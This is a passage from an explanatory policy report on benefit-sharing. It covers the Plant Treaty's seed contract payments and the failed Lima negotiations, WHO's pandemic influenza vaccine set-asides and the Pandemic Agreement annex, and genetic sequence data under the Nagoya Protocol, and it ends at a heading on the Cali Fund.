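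Suppose a company sells $40 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a variety that contains pool material and is closed to other breeders. It owes $77,000 under the product payment (0.77% of $10 million) or $200,000 under the crop-wide payment (0.5% of $40 million). The crop-wide payment is cheaper only if closed varieties with pool material make up more than about 65% of the company's sales of the crop (0.5 ÷ 0.77), or about $26 million in this example.

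| Company with $40 million of wheat seed sales | Product payment (0.77%) | Crop-wide payment (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million from a closed variety with pool material | $77,000 | $200,000 |
| $30 million from closed varieties with pool material | $231,000 | $200,000 |
| All varieties with pool material open to other breeders | nothing | $200,000 |
| No variety on sale contains pool material | nothing | $200,000 |

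A patent can close a variety to other breeders. Breeders in many countries rely instead on plant variety rights, which stop competitors from selling the variety but let them breed from it. The contract treats such a variety as open and only encourages its seller to contribute. This has some logic, because a company that lets rivals breed from its best wheat has already given something back. But it also lets a company earn a great deal from pool material and owe nothing. Most companies can see this when they order the seed, so few would volunteer for the crop-wide payment.

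### Millions of samples, very little money

By 1 August 2025 the secretariat had recorded 116,763 contracts covering more than 7 million samples, according to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025). That is about 60 samples per contract and 17 contracts a day since 2007. Providers in 69 countries sent seed to recipients in 189 countries. About 9% of the contracts went to recipients in countries outside the treaty, so breeders in those countries can still get seed. Wheat made up 43% of the samples, rice 15% and maize 11%, according to FAO's *Report to the Governing Body on the Implementation and Operations* (2025).

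Nearly a third of the 2.6 million samples offered through the pool come from gene banks in CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres that includes the International Rice Research Institute and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center. Eleven CGIAR gene banks, whose job is to distribute seed, have signed agreements with the Governing Body, and they offer 809,387 of their 823,080 samples, or 98%. Parties to the treaty report about 4.2 million samples in storage but offer only about 1.7 million, or 40%. Reluctance may explain part of this gap, but some of the samples are of crops not on the treaty's list or belong to holders that governments do not control. Without the CGIAR gene banks, the pool would depend much more on governments to declare what they hold.

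The money goes to the Benefit-sharing Fund, which pays for crop conservation and farming projects in developing countries. FAO's *Development of the Funding Target for the BSF* (2025) gives its income from the beginning to 16 May 2025:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users, under the contract | $824,680 | 2.2% |
| States, as donations | $33,118,873 | 90% |
| Seed industry associations, as donations | $1,401,929 | 3.8% |
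| International Fund for Agricultural Development | $1,500,000 | 4.1% |
| Others | $7,952 | under 0.1% |
| Total | $36,853,434 | 100% |

Only six users have paid, and one of them, the Dutch company Nunhems, supplied 89% of all user payments. These payments come to about 12 cents for each sample the pool has shipped. If every payer had used the 0.77% rate, they would correspond to about $107 million of seed sales over the life of the system. Norway and Italy together gave more than half of everything the Fund received.

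By October 2023 the Fund had invested $26 million in 81 projects in 67 developing countries, according to FAO's *The Benefit-sharing Fund* (2023). This money is useful, but the amount is small. In 1991 FAO reported an expert estimate that at least $500 million a year was needed, and the Fund has taken in less than a tenth of one year's amount in its entire existence. Breeders in developing countries also get free samples from the pool, which may well be worth more to them than the projects. But breeders in rich countries get free samples too, and the treaty also promised a share of the sales.

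### Why users pay so little

Breeding a variety from an old landrace or a wild plant often takes ten years or more. A sample that left a gene bank in 2007 could hardly have led to sales that required payment under the contract before the late 2010s. Delay is therefore a fair explanation for the first decade. By 2025 the contract had been in use for 18 years, and delay explains less with each year.

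The contract's exemption for open varieties matters more in the long run, because exempt sales will not require payment no matter how much time passes. When a company does owe a payment, it has to trace the pool material in its own breeding records and report the sales itself, and neither competitors nor the Governing Body can easily check its report.

Companies can also get many of the same seeds without the contract. Meienberg and Kloppenburg (2025), in *The Use of the SMTA by the USDA*, examined the gene banks of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which hold one of the world's largest collections. The United States joined the treaty in 2017 but says the pool covers only transfers between countries. Its gene banks therefore send seed to any US address without the contract, unless they received the seed under the contract. Since January 2024 they have required the contract for all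 seed going abroad, but in 2025 they stopped requiring it for leaves, DNA samples and other material that cannot be planted.

In 2024 these gene banks sent out about 180,000 samples, some 153,000 of them within the United States. The whole pool distributes about 400,000 a year under the contract. Companies received 27% of the sorghum samples that the USDA distributed between 2020 and 2024, and 54% in 2024 alone. (They also received 35% of the soybean seed lots in 2024, but the treaty does not list soybeans, so those shipments avoided no obligation.) A 2011 study found that at least half of the sorghum collection at a CGIAR centre in India was also available outside the pool. A seed company with a US office could therefore order, free of obligations, a variety that an African breeder could get only by accepting the contract.

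Meienberg and Kloppenburg work for organizations that campaign for open access to seeds, and the USDA did not give them the data they requested on its use of the contract. They infer that most of the sorghum went to companies without the contract. Their legal argument is supported by a 2005 guide to the treaty, in which two former FAO lawyers warned that exempting domestic transfers would create such a loophole. India also has separate rules for domestic users, but requires them to sign an agreement with similar duties.

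The International Seed Federation, which represents the industry, draws the opposite conclusion from low use of the contract. It argues that companies barely use the pool and so owe it little. In a survey that Meienberg and Kloppenburg quote, 16 companies with over 60% of world seed sales reported signing fewer than 1,400 contracts in 18 years, more than half of them for crops not on the list. The US sorghum figures show that companies do want gene-bank seed, at least for sorghum. But they don't show how much of that seed ends up in varieties that sell, and a company's own advanced lines are usually a much quicker starting point for a new variety than a land race. Both accounts can be partly right, but in either case a charge that falls due only when someone can trace a particular sample into a particular closed product will raise very little money.

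### The attempt at repair

In September 2013, the Governing Body set up a working group whose priority was to raise payments from users. *Estimating Income to Be Expected from Possible Changes in the Provisions* (Moeller and Stannard, 2014) described six ideas then under study. Two would rewrite the existing payment options, and a third would charge users when they receive the seed and deduct that sum from what they owe on later sales. The other three were to collect regular contributions from states based on seed sales, find new ways to attract voluntary money, and add more crops to the pool.

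FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) notes that Norway already bases an annual contribution on seed sales. This avoids the problem of tracing, because the state pays regardless of what material its seed companies use or where they got it. However, the sums from seed sales have been very small, and no treaty rule requires other states to do the same.

The negotiators concentrated on subscription. A subscriber would pay a small percentage of all its seed sales every year and could take whatever it wanted from the pool. The last draft of the revised contract, FAO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*, left two rates open, 0.01% and 0.1%, and allowed companies to limit the subscription to chosen crops. Companies with seed sales below a threshold would pay nothing, but the negotiators had not decided whether to set the threshold at $10 million, $15 million or $50 million. A subscriber could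 leave after ten years, with six months' notice, and would keep paying for two more years.

The company with $40 million of wheat sales would pay $40,000 a year at the higher rate, $4,000 at the lower one, or nothing under a $50 million threshold if it sold no other seed. These amounts are all far below the $200,000 it would owe under the present crop-wide payment. Subscription could still raise much more overall if the large companies joined, but whether the reform would bring in money depended largely on the disputed rate. A company with $1 billion of covered sales would pay $1 million a year at 0.1%, more than all users have paid since the Fund began. At 0.01% it would pay $100,000 a year and take more than eight years to match what all users have paid.

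Developing countries generally wanted subscription to be the only way to access the pool. Many developed countries also wanted to keep single access, under which a user pays when it sells a product containing pool material, because they expected the choice to attract more users. The draft closed one gap by making open varieties subject to payment too. But if both options are offered, companies that expect to owe little will choose single access, and the Fund will collect subscriptions only from those that would have owed more under single access. High single-access rates could correct for this, and delegates in Lima began to trade concessions on the structure for concessions on the rates. In July 2025, negotiators had also discussed a "partial subscription" as a compromise, according to IISD's *Time Ripe for Political Decision on Package of Measures to Enhance MLS*.

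Companies that subscribed would have paid on all their sales, so the source of a seed would not have mattered for them. But a company could still have stayed out if the USDA's collection already met its needs.

Developed countries wanted more crops in the pool in return for higher payments. They argued that more crops would make the pool more attractive and so increase its income. Switzerland had proposed including all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture. In 2019 negotiators tentatively agreed to cover everything that parties manage and control in public gene banks, with exemptions for a limited number of native species. The deal failed that November because the parties disagreed over payment rates and over whether users of genetic sequence data should also pay. The question of sequence data divided them again when talks resumed in 2022.

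By 2025 developing countries had become warier of expanding the crop list. The Group of 77, their main negotiating bloc, insisted that each state decide when and how to add its seeds, and that any new crops come with more money and with terms for sequence data, as Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) reported in *Seed Treaty* for the advocacy group Third World Network. Their reluctance is understandable, because developed countries were again asking them to contribute seeds before receiving their share of the proceeds. They had done so for nearly two decades, and the Fund's accounts showed that the promised share had amounted to little.

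### The breakdown in Lima

The Governing Body met in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025. Regions proposed payment rates that in some cases differed by a factor of ten, and most of the bargaining took place in private. On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, presented a compromise that he told delegates would give everyone something, though not everything. The meeting would adopt the revised contract, with both subscription and single access, and leave the rates and thresholds to the next session. Expert groups would work on the crop list and sequence data in the meantime.

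Developed countries mostly supported the chair. The United States warned that it had no mandate to continue the process unless the meeting adopted the contract. Developing countries objected that they had received a long legal text in English only, with no time to study it. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel counted nearly 146 bracketed passages, which mark disagreement, in the working group's draft and 42 in the chair's version. India, speaking for Asian developing countries, Latin America and the Near East, rejected the payment structure, the confidentiality clauses and the treatment of sequence data. Uganda, speaking for Africa, also refused to adopt the contract.

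The terms of the compromise were at least as awkward as the procedure. Developing countries would give up both a subscription-only system and compulsory payment for sequence data, in exchange for rates that nobody had set. Kopše could argue that the parties had explored every alternative over twelve years, and that postponing the crop list was a real concession. He then suggested weaker wording, such as "approving" the text with a view to adopting it later. Several delegations asked whether they would still be able to change it, but got no clear answer. The treaty's parties decide by consensus, and they had not reached it when he closed the item. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel blame Norway and Switzerland for the final failure, but Tsioumani and colleagues describe wide differences on nearly every point and doubt that another week would have produced a deal.

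The seed trade regretted the outcome. *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, in the trade publication Seed World, argued that breeders need wider access to diversity as the climate changes, and that without a reformed pool they would face separate national deals, higher costs and legal uncertainty. It accused governments of treating seeds as bargaining chips. But the provider countries have little else to bargain with, and once a crop is in the pool they can no longer use it to bargain for payment.

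The 2006 contract remains in force. Companies keep free access to the listed crops, and developing countries keep their other crops out of the pool. Neither side has lost anything it already had, which may help explain why both could leave the talks without a deal. Most of the damage is to the Fund, and delegates in Lima could not agree on a target for its income either.

The next session is due in 2027. *MLS spoiler alert*, a blog post, reports that the treaty's secretariat has prepared a comprehensive analysis of how the pool has worked since 2007, with a formal launch on 22 May 2026. Such analyses depend on what the parties let the secretariat collect and share. In Lima, Morocco proposed that only the Governing Body should see the details of individual contracts, in confidence where appropriate. Canada objected, and the delegates deleted the proposal.

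## Securing a share of the product in advance: pandemic viruses and vaccines

A seed company can pay what it owes the Plant Treaty's fund ten years after receiving the seed, and the money will still be useful. But in a pandemic, a country needs vaccine within months, when every other government wants the same doses and richer ones can outbid it. WHO's member states have therefore tried to agree on how to divide some of the vaccine before it exists. Under the influenza rules they adopted in 2011, companies that receive dangerous new viruses promise WHO a share of their future production (a "set-aside") or another benefit from a fixed list. In 2025 the member states agreed to extend this idea to other diseases, but they have not yet finished the rules.

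### From a patient's swab to a vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need new samples every year. Since 1952 they have relied on a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. A doctor's swab goes to the national influenza centre, a laboratory chosen by the country's health ministry. The centre sends anything unusual to one of WHO's collaborating centres, larger laboratories in cities such as Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. Scientists there compare the virus with known strains and help prepare a candidate vaccine virus, which companies use to make vaccine. The candidate has the surface proteins of the new strain but grows well in hens' eggs, which are used to make most influenza vaccine. For H5N1 bird flu, laboratories also remove the stretch of a gene that makes the virus so deadly to birds,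 because the virus would otherwise kill the eggs.

Before 2011, the companies owed nothing to the country that had sent the sample. This rarely caused disputes over seasonal influenza, but it caused a serious one over H5N1.

### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

Indonesia found H5N1 in poultry in 2003 and in a human patient in July 2005. By April 2009 the virus had killed 115 of the 141 people known to have caught it there, according to the National Academies' *The Development of the PIP Framework* (2019), which records a discussion among Indonesian, American and WHO participants. Makarim Wibisono, who gave the Indonesian account, said his country had sent its samples to WHO's network as the rules required. It then asked WHO for a stockpile of vaccine. WHO replied that it had no procedure for supplying countries and suggested approaching the maker of oseltamivir, an antiviral drug. The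 company quoted a wait of two years because advance orders had taken its whole output.

In December 2006 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that the country would send no more H5N1 samples. By then she had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia agreed to resume sharing in March 2007, after a meeting that WHO organized, but it sent samples only sporadically while negotiations continued.

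American officials feared that other countries would follow Indonesia and that the world would miss the start of a pandemic. Critics in the United States derided Indonesia's claim as "viral sovereignty". In *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, Rourke (2020) describes how the claim broke with decades of practice and with scientists' norms of openness. Wibisono answered that states' sovereignty under the Convention on Biological Diversity extends to viruses.

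The refusal was dangerous, because a vaccine made without the Indonesian strains might have worked poorly against them, in Indonesia and elsewhere. But it was more effective than asking, which had only got Indonesia a referral to a company that had sold out. Five months after the refusal, WHO's assembly began the process that led to new rules.

The 2009 H1N1 pandemic then gave developing countries more evidence for their complaint. Rich states had reserved most of the vaccine in advance. Several promised to donate about a tenth of theirs, but some put their own people first when supplies were delayed. WHO delivered about 78 million doses to 77 countries, most of them after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

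Negotiators disagreed mainly about what a standard contract should contain. According to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*, developing countries wanted it to make specific benefits a condition of receiving samples and to deal with patents on the resulting products. Developed countries wanted it to cover neither. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, the compromise reached in May 2011, put benefits into the contract but let companies choose among them.

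### Two contracts and a menu

The Framework is a resolution of WHO's assembly that is not binding by itself but creates obligations through two standard contracts. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), it applies only to H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, so seasonal viruses are still shared without these terms.

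One contract covers transfers within the laboratory network. National centres send their viruses on and consent to further transfers, and neither the sending nor the receiving laboratory should seek patents on the samples. An online system tracks each sample as it enters, moves through and leaves the network.

The other contract is between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives a sample. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list in WHO's *SMTA 2*:

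- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to makers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it to those makers, or to WHO, without royalties

Companies that make other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar list. Universities need only consider contributing.

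The words "as it produces it" matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a company makes 100 million doses a month and rich states have ordered 600 million in advance. If it fills orders in turn, nobody else gets a dose until the seventh month. If it must deliver 10% to WHO as it produces the vaccine, WHO gets 10 million doses in the first month. The rich states then receive 90 million a month, so they wait about three weeks longer for their last doses, while other countries can start vaccinating six months sooner.

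The menu gives companies considerable discretion, as Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* notes. A company that makes both vaccines and antivirals could meet its obligations without promising any vaccine. Until 2019, companies could also avoid the contract by paying another laboratory to work with the virus for them. WHO's members closed that gap, and a company now has to sign if a contractor uses the samples on its behalf to bring a product to market.

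A larger gap is sequence data, the genetic code stored as a digital file. The contract applies to physical samples, and *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that the Framework's definition of these excludes such data. If a company could make an approved vaccine from sequence data alone, WHO could not require it to sign the contract. In the 2019 volume, Anne Huvos, who managed the Framework at WHO, called this problem hypothetical for influenza vaccines because regulatory procedures still required the virus itself. The problem would become real if regulators and manufacturers changed their methods.

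### The yearly contribution

Companies that use the network also contribute a total of $28 million a year towards it, a figure originally calculated as half the network's running cost, according to the National Academies' *Pathogen Sharing for Influenza Vaccine Production* (2022). Under rules that WHO's Executive Board adopted in 2012, up to 10% pays for administration. Of the remainder, 70% goes to preparing countries for a pandemic and 30% goes into a reserve for responding to one. If administration takes the full 10%, this leaves $17.6 million a year for preparation and $7.6 million for the reserve.

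Sources disagree on whether companies have to pay. The National Academies describe the contribution as a requirement, but *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), an article from the French vaccine maker Sanofi and a consultancy, calls it voluntary and says most makers pay. Companies have paid over $350 million in total, about nine-tenths of what 14 full years of contributions would have brought. That is more than 400 times what users have paid into the Plant Treaty's fund.

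Much of this difference comes from how WHO calculates the charge. Influenza companies split a fixed total according to their sales of seasonal vaccine, which they make every year even without a pandemic. This means nobody has to trace samples into products, which the Plant Treaty's product payment does require. It also helps that there are few companies and they all need the network's viruses regularly. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, WHO invites companies to comment on its spending plans, but they feel it takes too little account of what they say.

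The money has supported work in 86 countries. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, report that 47 of the 48 countries whose medicines regulators received help later licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Eight of these countries, which had received no vaccine in the 2009 pandemic, licensed one within 15 days of WHO's emergency approval. All three authors work for WHO, and they don't compare these countries with others that had no such help. Still, this seems a sensible use of the money, because a country that cannot approve a vaccine cannot use the doses set aside for it.

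### How many doses WHO can count on

WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with companies and laboratories, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secure up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 test kits. Seventeen are with vaccine makers that would produce about 87% of the world's pandemic vaccine. Together these makers have promised WHO about 11% of world output, or on average between 12% and 13% of their own.

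Rawlings and colleagues calculate that this would give WHO about 940 million doses in the first 12 months in the best case. Sanofi's article cites WHO estimates that total output would be 8.26 billion doses a year in the best case and 4.13 billion in a moderate one, and 11% of the moderate figure is about 450 million. People would probably need two doses each, so WHO could protect around 470 million people in the best case and 230 million in the moderate one, or between 3% and 6% of the world's population. That would cover health workers and many of the most vulnerable people in poor countries, but not the general population.

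In 2018 Huvos put the total at about 400 million doses, so it appears to have more than doubled. Because WHO's share has risen only from about 10% to about 11%, most of the increase comes from a higher estimate of what the world's factories could produce.

None of this vaccine exists yet, and *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls it a virtual stockpile. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so it is still unknown whether companies will deliver the vaccine.

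### Is access better protected than benefits?

In *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, the legal scholar Michelle Rourke (2019) examined the Framework and its contracts and doubted that they would work in a pandemic as a bargain between the states that supply viruses and the companies that use them. She found that the contract among laboratories secures viruses for WHO and the contract with companies secures viruses for the companies, but that the contract with companies may not secure anything tangible for the countries that supplied the viruses.

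Her main reason is that no contract connects those countries to the companies. Indonesia, say, gives a virus to the network, WHO passes it to a company, and the company promises vaccine to WHO. If the company fails to deliver, Indonesia has no contract to enforce. Even if the company delivers, a country that supplied the crucial sample has no claim of its own to the doses, because WHO allocates them according to risk and need, with priority for developing countries, especially affected ones.

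*Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* adds that WHO has been a weaker bargainer than developing countries had hoped. WHO's only strong threat is to withhold the virus, but doing that to a large vaccine maker in a pandemic would delay vaccine for everyone. It therefore has to get good terms before a pandemic, when companies are in less of a hurry. If supplying countries conclude that they are committed to sharing viruses but can't count on receiving benefits in return, they may prefer to deal with companies directly.

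Rawlings and colleagues answer much of Rourke's argument, though they don't mention her. The 17 contracts are legally binding and commit companies to deliver from the start of production, so WHO doesn't have to raise money and join a queue to buy vaccine. This is a good reply on the number of commitments, since most of the industry has signed. The contracts don't give supplying countries any direct claim, though that may be a reasonable trade-off for sending doses where the disease is spreading fastest.

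Their reply on delivery is weaker, and they largely concede the point. The contracts are subject to national customs and export rules. If governments prohibit vaccine exports, a company willing to honour its contract may still be unable to ship WHO's doses. If half of the promised 940 million doses came from factories in countries with such bans, WHO would have 470 million until those governments lifted them.

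### COVAX: buying after the pandemic had begun

WHO had no set-aside of COVID-19 vaccines because its contracts covered only influenza. In 2020, WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly for countries of all incomes, with donors paying for the poorer ones. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, mainly for the 20% of each country's population at highest risk.

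Rich states were also buying for themselves. Britain and the United States began signing contracts with vaccine makers in the spring of 2020, and by the end of the year several rich countries had ordered enough to vaccinate their people more than once. They took a risk, because any of the vaccines could have failed in trials, and their money helped companies build factories before the results were known. But ordering early put them ahead of most other countries in the queue.

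COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain started vaccinating. COVAX relied on the Serum Institute of India for much of its early supply. In late March, as infections in India surged, the Indian government stopped nearly all vaccine exports, and COVAX received almost nothing more from the company until late November. By the end of the year COVAX had delivered about 900 million doses, less than half its target, and about two-thirds of them arrived in the last three months. Many of the late doses were surplus from rich countries. In December alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because they would soon expire.

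Rawlings and colleagues report that a year after vaccination began, high-income countries had fully vaccinated about 70% of their people and low-income countries 4%. They cite a model in which equal sharing would have reduced infections over the first six months by about 26% in low-income countries and 15% in high-income ones. If the model is right, rich countries as a group lost by hoarding. But a single government, under scrutiny from its voters, could still expect to do better by vaccinating its own people first while the others shared, which is another case of free riding.

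Many countries besides India restricted exports. According to Sanofi's article, 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines or the materials for making them. A vaccine factory needs hundreds of components from many countries, so a restriction on one component could slow production elsewhere.

A set-aside would have solved only part of COVAX's problem. If every maker had owed 10% from the first day, poorer countries would not have had to wait behind the early buyers. But COVAX did have a contract with the Serum Institute, and India's export restrictions still kept it from getting the doses. To address this, the trade economist Chad Bown proposes an agreement among producing countries with enforceable limits on export restrictions, joint subsidies to expand production and monitoring of supply chains. Governments would give up a power they value most in an emergency, so they would probably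 want the extra production in return. Spreading factories over more countries would also help, since Africa has none that makes influenza vaccine in bulk.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

WHO's members began negotiating a wider treaty while COVAX was still falling behind. Developing countries particularly wanted a fixed share of production from each participating manufacturer, and they got it in April 2025, according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). The assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The United States, which had announced its withdrawal from WHO, did not take part.

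Article 12, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets up a system for sharing pathogens and benefits "on an equal footing". Each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alert in the International Health Regulations, the manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it produces them. It would have to donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for WHO to buy at affordable prices, with flexibility according to the manufacturer's nature and capacity.

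If a company makes 1 billion doses at 100 million a month, the full target is 200 million doses. Each month, WHO would receive 10 million free doses and could buy another 10 million. The table compares this with the two vaccine options in the influenza contract.

| Arrangement | Donated to WHO | Reserved for WHO at affordable prices | Left for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza contract, 10% donated | 100 million | none | 900 million |
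| Influenza contract, 10% reserved | none | 100 million | 900 million |
| Pandemic Agreement, full 20% target | 100 million | 100 million | 800 million |
| Pandemic Agreement, donation minimum only | 100 million | none | 900 million |

The last row is possible because 20% is a target and only the donation has a fixed minimum. How close companies come to the target will depend on the contracts that WHO negotiates.

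If the market price is $10 a dose and the affordable price is $4, the company gives up $1 billion on the donated doses and $600 million on the reserved ones. That is 16% of the $10 billion it could have earned, assuming it could have sold every dose. WHO or the receiving countries must pay $400 million for the reserved doses. The donated half of the promise is safer, because a reservation is worth little to a country that can't pay.

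The set-aside applies only in a pandemic emergency, and most outbreaks never become one. For example, the 20% target would not have applied to the 2026 Ebola outbreak even if the Agreement had been in force. Article 12 also calls for benefits in lesser emergencies, but leaves the size of those benefits to an annex.

The Agreement also recognizes that emergency trade measures should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", but it leaves each government to judge whether its own measures meet that standard. The annex must help vaccine makers to export, but Article 12 doesn't specify what happens if a government blocks those exports.

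### The unfinished annex

The annex must define which pathogens the system covers, who has to sign contracts and on what terms. Governments can't sign the Agreement until WHO's assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026. The deadline is now the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), a news item of 13 November.

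Article 12 requires all parts of the system to start at the same time. This addresses the old complaint that developing countries hand over their resources first and then wait for the benefits. It also means no part can start until negotiators have agreed on every part.

Developed and developing countries disagree most about whether users may access pathogen data anonymously. Developed countries have pressed for rapid sharing, in some versions with anonymous access, and have resisted requiring every user to sign an enforceable contract, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries want users to register and accept standard terms. They argue that they would otherwise give up their data with no enforceable claim on the resulting vaccines.

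The case for fast access is strong. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and two days later the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine. Even a week of negotiation over terms would have had a cost in lives. But Moderna could do this without a sample and without owing anyone anything, which is just what developing countries object to. WHO can't collect vaccine from a company if it doesn't know that the company used the data. Registration need not take long, since a database can ask for a name and a click on standard terms and then release the file at once. So the argument about speed tells against slow negotiations over each sample more than against registration. (Open sequence databases raise wider questions about charging for information.)

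Negotiators also disagree about when a country must share. In September 2026 they came closer to agreeing on a sequence of steps, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network, which is close to the developing countries. A country would identify a pathogen and assess its risk, notify WHO, and make samples and data available through designated laboratories and databases, with a permanent identifier attached to each. Negotiators have not agreed whether countries would be legally obliged to follow these steps.

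Many developed countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. The European Union worries that a government might find a dangerous pathogen and not report it because it poses no active risk yet. Other countries reply that scientists may find a new virus in wild animals in a remote area, where it poses no immediate threat to people, and that countries should assess the risk before reporting. Both concerns are reasonable, and a short deadline for the risk assessment might address them.

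The developing countries seem to have the better argument on benefits outside a full pandemic. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause a lesser international emergency but would not commit to sharing products during one. One delegate from a developing country said his side could not accept a duty to share pathogens without contracts and early benefits. If an outbreak is dangerous enough to justify asking a country for samples, it would be odd to refuse that country vaccine because the outbreak isn't a pandemic. Negotiators could also start with a shorter list of pathogens, as countries from both camps have suggested.

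Questions about licences and money are also unresolved. Developing countries want licences that let their own companies make the products, which would reduce their dependence on other countries' exports. The Agreement provides for transfers of technology "as mutually agreed", a phrase that protects companies from being forced to share their technology. A company in a developing country would also need know-how and a suitable factory, so a licence agreed before a pandemic is much more useful than one granted during it.

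Article 12 already calls for annual payments but doesn't set an amount. Developing countries want payments tied to the revenue from pathogen materials and data. As with seeds, these would be hard to collect if someone had to trace each product back to a sample. A fixed charge on the industry, like the one for influenza, would be easier to collect, but companies that gain little from the system would pay as much as those that gain a lot.

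Vaccine makers worry that nobody buys pandemic vaccine between pandemics. In its article, Sanofi argues that makers size their factories for seasonal influenza vaccine, 97% of which is used by high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Sanofi wants more countries to vaccinate against seasonal influenza, governments to commit to purchases in advance, and export waivers. It also suggests adapting COVAX's advance purchase fund for poorer countries, whose needs would probably exceed WHO's set-aside. These proposals would benefit Sanofi commercially, but the underlying point is sound. If total output is small, a fifth of it provides few doses, and a set-aside that made companies less willing to build factories could leave everyone with less vaccine.

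Companies also have some choice about taking part. Article 12 puts obligations on "participating" manufacturers and leaves the annex to make participation attractive or hard to avoid. Influenza companies signed because they needed the network's viruses. If other manufacturers can download everything they need anonymously, they will have much less reason to sign, and WHO could end up with a claim to 20% of the output of very few companies.

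## Charging for information that anyone can copy: genetic sequence data

The dispute over anonymous access to pathogen data is part of a wider dispute over sequence data from plants, animals and microbes. Treaty texts call such data digital sequence information, and most of it is in free online databases. Governments have been discussing since 2016 how companies that profit from it should pay. Their older method, which required a permit and a contract for each physical sample, raised little money even when companies still needed the samples.

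### A permit and a contract for each sample

The Nagoya Protocol took effect in 2014 and has 142 parties. It turns the Convention on Biological Diversity's rules on consent and agreed terms into a working procedure. Suppose a cosmetics company wants to study the resin of a tree in a country that has passed a law under the Protocol. The company applies to the national authority for a permit and negotiates terms, such as a fee for access, a payment when a product reaches trials and a royalty on sales. If local people's knowledge led the company to the tree, it may owe them something too. The company's home government must take measures to ensure that the company obtained the resin legally.

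In the first half of 2026, 103 countries published reports on how this had gone. A July review by Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, covered all of them. Sixty-five countries had a national law on access and benefit sharing, but only 22 reported receiving any money. Over an average of about 8.5 years, those 22 received about $50 million, plus about $4 million for traditional knowledge, an average of roughly $280,000 a year each. India reported $35.1 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million, South Africa $4.6 million, Indonesia $2.4 million and Brazil $2.0 million, which leaves about $4.6 million for the other 17.

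The lawyers say their totals are broadly consistent with the Convention secretariat's synthesis of the reports. The totals may be somewhat low because some governments left the question blank instead of entering zero.

Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a single large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year to comply with these laws, and that a few spend over $10 million. One of those few would spend more on lawyers and record-keeping than the roughly $6.2 million that all 22 countries together receive in a year. The estimate comes from the firm's own practice, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the fund that is meant to do better, so he has an interest in the comparison. It is still plausible, because a company has to do the paperwork for every sample, while very few samples lead to a product that earns royalties.

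### How sequencing breaks the link

Suppose a botanist collects a leaf under a permit, sequences its DNA and uploads the sequence to a public database, as scientific journals usually require. A chemist on another continent downloads the file, orders a synthetic copy of one gene and puts it into yeast, which makes a useful enzyme. The botanist's contract may have covered sequence data, but it doesn't bind the chemist, who never handled the leaf or signed anything.

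The provider country will probably never hear about the enzyme. Three linked databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, hold most public sequences and record 34 million downloads a year, according to Asianet Newsable. Users can download anonymously. Only 16% of the sequences list a country of origin, according to a 2024 study for the Convention cited in the same article. Nithin Ramakrishnan of Third World Network complained to Dialogue Earth that many databases still have no field for it, El Espectador reports.

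Better records would solve only part of the problem. A company might compare 10,000 versions of an enzyme and design a new one that matches none of them. If the records for those versions were typical, the company could name a country of origin for about 1,600, and it would still have no sensible way to decide how much each had contributed to the new one.

Several governments have extended their laws to sequence data anyway. Of the 22 countries that reported income, 14, including Brazil, Costa Rica, India and South Africa, have laws that cover this data. Such a law gives a country a claim against users it can identify, mainly companies that do business there.

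Open access to the databases lets a researcher in Nairobi use the same files as one in Boston, and it let Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days. Requiring a permit for each file would slow such work, and most of the files will never earn anyone money.

### What the Cali Fund asks companies to pay

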